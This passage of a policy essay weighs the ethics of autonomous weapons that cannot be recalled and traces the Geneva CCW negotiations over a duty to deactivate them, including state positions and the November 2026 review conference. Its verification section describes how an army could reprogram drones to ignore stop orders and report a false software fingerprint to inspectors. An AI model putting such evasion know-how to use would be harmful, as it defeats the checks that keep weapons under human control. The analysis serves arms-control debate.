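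Limits set in advance have two weaknesses. First, commanders have to estimate how often conditions change, and they have a reason to underestimate it because they want to use the weapon. Second, some changes affect every target at once. A ceasefire makes every attack still in progress wrong, and past experience of the area does not help anyone predict when one will happen.

The duty to cancel an attack is therefore not a sufficient reason to reject every weapon that cannot be recalled. It does support a narrower rule, that nobody should let such a weapon act alone for longer than they can vouch for the area and the targets in it. The Geneva draft of December 2025 has a similar rule, which prohibits using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Under the narrower rule, a V2U without a receiver might be acceptable for a few minutes over a trench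 line that a reconnaissance drone has just filmed, but not for an hour over a town.

The rule would not have prevented every bad attack. The flight to Zaporizhzhia took only minutes, and sending an armed drone to a petrol station in a city full of civilians was already wrong at launch.

### Dignity

Some critics, including the Holy See, think a machine should never decide to kill a person, however well it recognises targets and however reliably it stops. A common argument is that a machine cannot understand what it means to end a life, so it treats its victim as data that match a profile. For these critics, a working stop command would not make the weapon acceptable, because the machine would still decide whom to kill whenever nobody intervened.

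The best objection to the dignity argument is that ordinary weapons do not treat their victims any better. A gunner who shells a trench from 20 kilometres away does not consider each soldier in it. A drone that could recognise a surrender would give those soldiers a chance to surrender, which a shell does not. A defender of the argument can reply that the gunner decided to kill the people in that trench, whereas nobody decided to kill the particular person a searching drone finds. But a commander who sends the drone to kill any soldier in a certain wood has made a decision rather like the gunner's.

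An army would also struggle to explain to civilians why, to protect their dignity, it chose a weapon that kills more of them. The dignity argument is more persuasive as a reason to prefer human decisions when the expected harm is about the same. It gives no reason to ban guns that shoot down missiles, since no person is the target. The ICRC draws a similar distinction. After the November conference, it again urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people or are unpredictable, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

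### Responsibility

Another argument starts from the idea that someone must be answerable for each death in war. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills a family. The programmers warned the army that the weapon might make mistakes, the commander could not have predicted this one, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. Then nobody can fairly be blamed. Sparrow was among the first to argue that using such weapons is therefore wrong. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the international campaign for a treaty, says that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control.

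A commander who chooses to launch a weapon he cannot predict can be held responsible for a death he did not foresee, as a drunk driver can. This rebuts most of the moral argument that nobody is responsible, but less of the legal one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention, and a commander who took a foolish risk may have had neither. His state could still owe compensation. The gap in responsibility also exists without autonomy, since the British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot crew had followed its rules.

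The Geneva draft says that responsibility cannot pass to machines and that states and individuals remain accountable at all times. This rules out blaming the machine, but it does not identify who should answer for a particular strike. According to ThePrint, the chair of the talks has reported the view that new rules are needed to close "supposed accountability gaps" in existing law.

Longo describes an opposite danger, the "moral crumple zone", in which unclear rules tend to leave the operator nearest the machine with the blame, even if that person could have done little. Longo writes mainly about rescue work, but a badly designed stop button could have the same effect on a battlefield. Suppose an army has one operator supervise 20 drones with an abort control that jamming usually blocks. After a bad strike, investigators can point out that he was supervising the attack and did not stop it.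 The control may therefore protect his superiors from blame more than it protects civilians.

### Whether autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm

These arguments would matter less if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that such weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harm. It cited no study in that statement, and its tests over Zaporizhzhia give little support to the claim.

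A better argument than Russia's for allowing autonomous drones that nobody can recall is that they could kill fewer civilians than artillery shells, which cannot be recalled either. Suppose an army needs 60 shells to destroy a gun, and each shell kills 0.01 civilians on average. The expected toll is 0.6 deaths. If three autonomous drones with small warheads can do the same job, and each kills 0.05 civilians on average, the expected toll is 0.15. An army that refused to use the drones because nobody could recall them would kill four times as many civilians on average.

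This case for autonomous drones depends on comparing them with artillery. Much of their benefit comes from accuracy and a small warhead. A remotely piloted drone has both, and its operator can abort the strike while the link works. Piloted drones are therefore the fairer comparison, and autonomy improves on them mainly where jamming or a shortage of pilots would otherwise force the army back to artillery.

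Cheap and accurate weapons may also lead to more attacks. If the army in the example used its drones to attack five times as often, the expected toll would be 0.75 deaths, which is more than the shells caused. Whether autonomous weapons save civilians therefore depends partly on how many attacks commanders order once they have them, which a test of the weapon alone cannot measure.

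## The Geneva negotiations and the duty to deactivate

No treaty in force requires a drone that chooses its own targets to have an off switch. The closest thing is a draft clause that diplomats in Geneva have been revising under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which contains the rules on self-destructing mines. Some delegations treat the clause as a minimum requirement, others as one example of good practice.

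### Why consensus shapes the text

The CCW's parties took up the subject in 2013, when they agreed to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts followed. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. In a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, counted 30 days of formal meetings over the next three years.

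Under consensus, a decision passes only if none of the 128 parties objects. This gives every state an effective veto, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* points out. A state often doesn't need to use its veto, because the threat can be enough to get a clause softened or dropped. On 3 September 2026, for instance, the chair removed a paragraph against making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. According to the United Nations transcript, some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which implies a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

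The advantage of consensus is that Russia, the United States and China find it harder to disown a text they have accepted.

### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 lists five measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control, four of which affect when a weapon stops.

One measure in the draft would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements for a weapon operating on its own. The draft contains no figures, unlike the mine protocol, which specifies 30 and 120 days, so the limit on duration could be nine minutes or nine hours. Users should also be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, which rules out some choices, but two careful commanders could still choose very different numbers.

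The draft would also confine the weapon to a "defined perimeter" and to military objects. It does not specify what a drone should do when jamming or spoofing prevents it from determining its position.

Another measure would prevent the system from "significantly" modifying its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. A drone could not extend its search from one hour to three, or add vans to a target list that contained only tanks. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some participants at a January consultation worried about the word "significantly". If a drone moves its boundary outward by 200 metres ten times, each change may look insignificant, but the drone can end up two kilometres outside the area its crew chose.

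As written, this measure would also restrict changes that make a weapon safer. A drone that detects a school and halves its search area has arguably modified its parameters significantly, so it would need a person's permission. A better rule would let a weapon tighten its limits on its own but not loosen them.

### What "and/or" permits

Under the deactivation clause, states should ensure that a weapon "can be deactivated in a timely manner" and/or has a mechanism that makes it destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The table shows how the clause applies to four versions of the same drone.

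| Drone | Does it comply? | Would it stop for a ceasefire agreed after launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver, no timer | Yes | Yes, if the order gets through |
| Receiver and six-hour self-destruct timer | Yes | Yes, if the order gets through; otherwise when the timer runs out |
| No receiver, six-hour self-destruct timer | Yes | Only when the timer runs out |
| No receiver and no timer | Arguably | Only when its battery runs flat |

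The last row depends on the meaning of "self-deactivation", which the draft does not define. The mine protocol defines it as the irreversible exhaustion of a part such as a battery, and a manufacturer could argue that every battery-powered drone meets that definition. One reply is that a crew can recharge a flight battery, so the exhaustion is not irreversible. Another is that the fuze may still work after the motors stop. But if the manufacturer won the argument, almost any small drone would comply without modification, including a V2U with no receiver.

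The word "timely" does not close this gap, because it applies only to the first half of the clause. The draft sets no deadline for self-destruction and no maximum failure rate.

The "or" is sensible because a timer still works when jamming blocks a stop order. A stronger clause would require every autonomous weapon to have a time limit, and a receiver for stop orders unless the state could show that a receiver would be useless.

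### What states wanted in September 2026

The experts began their last session on 31 August 2026 with a shorter version of the clause. The delegate of the United Arab Emirates said it provides that weapons can be "deactivated or neutralized in a timely manner", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript from the first days of the session. Without the "and/or", a state would find it harder to defend a six-hour timer as timely. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September, urged states to keep this clause.

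The United States objected to the phrase "in a timely manner" because the law of war does not impose time limits on weapons in the abstract. It proposed measures, "to the extent feasible", to neutralise or deactivate a weapon that "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated". It took this idea from the mine protocol's rule on scattered anti-vehicle mines. A drone is no better than a mine at detecting when it has stopped serving its military purpose.

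The American delegation proposed a second clause, on measures to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement" or otherwise intervene, again to the extent feasible. This is closer to a stop command than anything in the December draft. It would cover an attack that still serves a military purpose but has become unlawful, for example because a family has walked up to the target.

China preferred to leave more to developers. It argued that some small weapons deactivate automatically once they lose contact.

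| Version | What it would require | What a drone without a receiver would need |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | Timely deactivation "and/or" a self-acting mechanism | A timer, or arguably just a battery |
| Text at the start of the September session | Timely deactivation or neutralisation | Perhaps a short timer |
| American proposal | Deactivation and intervention "to the extent feasible" | Nothing, if neither is feasible |
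| Chinese proposal | Deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed" | Nothing, if its developers see no need |

In the duty to deactivate, as in the duty to cancel an attack, the word "feasible" is reasonable only if lawyers also apply it to the design and choice of the drone. Otherwise, a manufacturer can create an excuse for not stopping the weapon by leaving out the receiver for stop commands.

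Ireland wanted a more general rule, under which people would remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, a person probably could not intervene meaningfully. Finland said that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack, though it claimed that onboard software still could. Norway answered that the rule would not require constant control, but that if the law requires someone to reassess an attack at a given moment, that person must be able to act on the result. Pakistan added that acting with care is different from having the ability to act. Norway and Pakistan have the better argument, because a rule can exempt the last seconds of a weapon's dive and still cover the three hours of searching before it.

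Delegations also disagreed about the other limits. Denmark welcomed the fact that the chair's text no longer mentioned the number of engagements, but the ICRC, Nigeria and Norway wanted it put back. Norway called such a limit a practical way to make a weapon wait for fresh authorisation after a set number of attacks. This would matter mainly for weapons that can attack repeatedly, such as sentry guns. China wanted to keep the limit on types of target and drop those on duration and area.

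Israel wanted to prohibit only those changes to mission parameters that would violate the law of war, a rule that would add almost nothing to existing law. Belgium wanted only someone operating the system to approve changes, so that a manufacturer's employee could not.

### Whether the deactivation clause survived

The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September. The official date is 4 September because the chair stopped the clock the evening before so the session could formally finish on time. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists the final report among the session's documents. Published accounts of the adoption do not quote a deactivation clause, so it is uncertain whether the final text contains one.

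The best evidence that the final text keeps the deactivation clause comes from Human Rights Watch, which took part in the session and reported what the text left out. It listed ethical considerations and the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, but not deactivation. The organisation had asked states only days earlier to keep the clause, so it would probably have mentioned its removal. This is not proof, and it does not show whether the Americans got the words "to the extent feasible" into the text.

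Human Rights Watch also reports that the final version no longer refers to design and development, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The omission matters because engineers decide whether a drone has a receiver, which it needs to get a stop command, long before a crew launches it.

Türkiye put its reading of the clause on mission parameters on record on the last evening, so the clause was still in the text then. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye understands the clause to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. If a commander authorised a six-hour search for any military vehicle, the weapon would therefore have little need to change those parameters.

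The chair recorded that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, regardless of the main purpose its designers intended. A drone that normally waits for approval but can choose its own target when its communications link fails should therefore count as one.

A Lieber Institute post concludes that the report does little more than repeat existing law. The criticism is fair if every measure on stopping the weapons is optional.

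### The review conference of November 2026

By early September, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate binding rules. They included a majority of CCW parties (70 of 128), but the CCW does not decide by majority. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations asked the Seventh Review Conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

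The United Nations General Assembly decides by majority. In October, 163 states in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. That is 35 more states than belong to the CCW, but the resolution cannot oblige any state to negotiate.

The review conference opened on 16 November and ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate. Anews reports that the experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said it settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Diplomats will probably argue over the same clauses under either word, but "develop" does not commit them to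 aim for a treaty.

Russia and the United States opposed binding rules. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, the Guardian reported that Russia obstructed tougher restrictions by dragging out the talks. Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. It supported human control but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. This would let Russia decide that choosing a V2U's targets before launch is enough control.

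Türkiye, like Russia and the United States, had said that the experts' work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. Its position on control is more moderate than some campaigners'. In September it told the experts that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects, which does not necessarily mean controlling the weapon directly. But it said that the listed measures, including deactivation, were already a minimum and must not become optional.

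Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate". The group wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Its March statement, *Box IV* (2026), had asked states to turn the draft into a binding instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, was more positive and said the path to binding rules was "still open". Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026.

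### Whether anyone could verify a duty to deactivate

Even if the experts agree that every autonomous weapon must be able to deactivate, the December draft would have each state check its own weapons through legal reviews. Each state could choose whether to share its practices with others, and the draft allows for national security and commercial secrecy. Türkiye also put on record that the final report does not require anyone to share source code or training data. An outsider would therefore have to trust the state that built the weapon.

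Under a stricter treaty, inspectors could pick 20 drones from a depot, check each for a receiver, launch them without warheads and order them to stop. They would also need to know that the army will still be using the same software next month. A common method is to compute a fingerprint of the code, a number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one character. However, someone who reprograms a drone to ignore stop orders can also program it to report the old fingerprint. A tamper-resistant chip that computes the fingerprint itself each time the drone starts would make this harder, provided the inspectors trust the chip's manufacturer.

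Even an honest inspection can quickly go out of date. If 1% of a large stock of drones had altered software, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But the army could load new software onto all its drones the night after the inspectors left. It might not even need to change the code, because the crew enters the search time before each flight. A munition limited to 30 minutes one day could be given nine hours the next without changing its software fingerprint.

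States also struggle to keep their national reviews up to date with software changes. Participants at the January consultation pointed out that developers continuously update AI systems. If a company releases an update every two weeks and a review takes three months, about six new versions will appear before the review ends. Under the draft, states would repeat the review only after changes that significantly affect targeting, engagement or the weapon's expected effects. An update to the radio software could break the abort command, and a state might not recognise it as such a change.

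Hardware limits are easier to verify than software limits. A fuze can have its own battery or clock, separate from the drone's main computer, so that no software update can extend the time the fuze stays live. Inspectors could open the fuze and measure how long it lasts. Hardware limits are also less flexible, because a commander who needs a ten-hour search cannot use a fuze that goes dead after six.

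In wartime, much of the evidence would come from wreckage. Ukrainian investigators have already found Russian drones with no antennas for reaching an operator. If a treaty required a receiver, an intact drone without one would be strong evidence of a violation. The "and/or" in the December wording makes the duty easier to meet and also harder to enforce. Under that wording, the same drone would prove little, because it might have had a timer, and investigators would have to show that it did not.

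A duty that nobody can fully verify may still be useful. It would give military lawyers a reason to reject a design, and buyers a requirement to put in their contracts. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers does not provide for inspections, yet states seem to have largely respected it. But armies had much less use for blinding lasers than they now have for drones that work under jamming.

### A treaty outside the CCW

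If the two years end without a binding protocol, the states that want one could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. States dissatisfied with the CCW's mine rules did this in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines completely, and another group did it in 2008 to ban most cluster munitions.

Without a veto, supporters could replace "and/or" with "and", and set a maximum time after which every weapon must deactivate. They could add the ban the ICRC wants on targeting people. They could also restore the paragraph on manufacture and transfer, which might oblige members to stop their companies from supplying parts for prohibited weapons.

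The main drawback of negotiating a new treaty in another forum is that the states whose weapons matter most would not join. Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel never joined either of the earlier bans. Russia has said that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums would be counterproductive, so a new treaty would probably not restrict its V2U drone.

Membership might also be much smaller than the 163 states that supported the October resolution. Only 76 had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Some members might later leave, as Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave the mine ban in 2025, citing the threat from Russia. A country facing drones that nobody can recall may be equally reluctant to give up its own.

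States have options other than adopting a treaty or doing nothing. A researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute writes in Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that policymakers are considering a range of them. A voluntary standard under which every drone deactivates within a set number of hours could protect more people than a binding duty to deactivate weapons "to the extent feasible", because an army could test its drones against the time limit.
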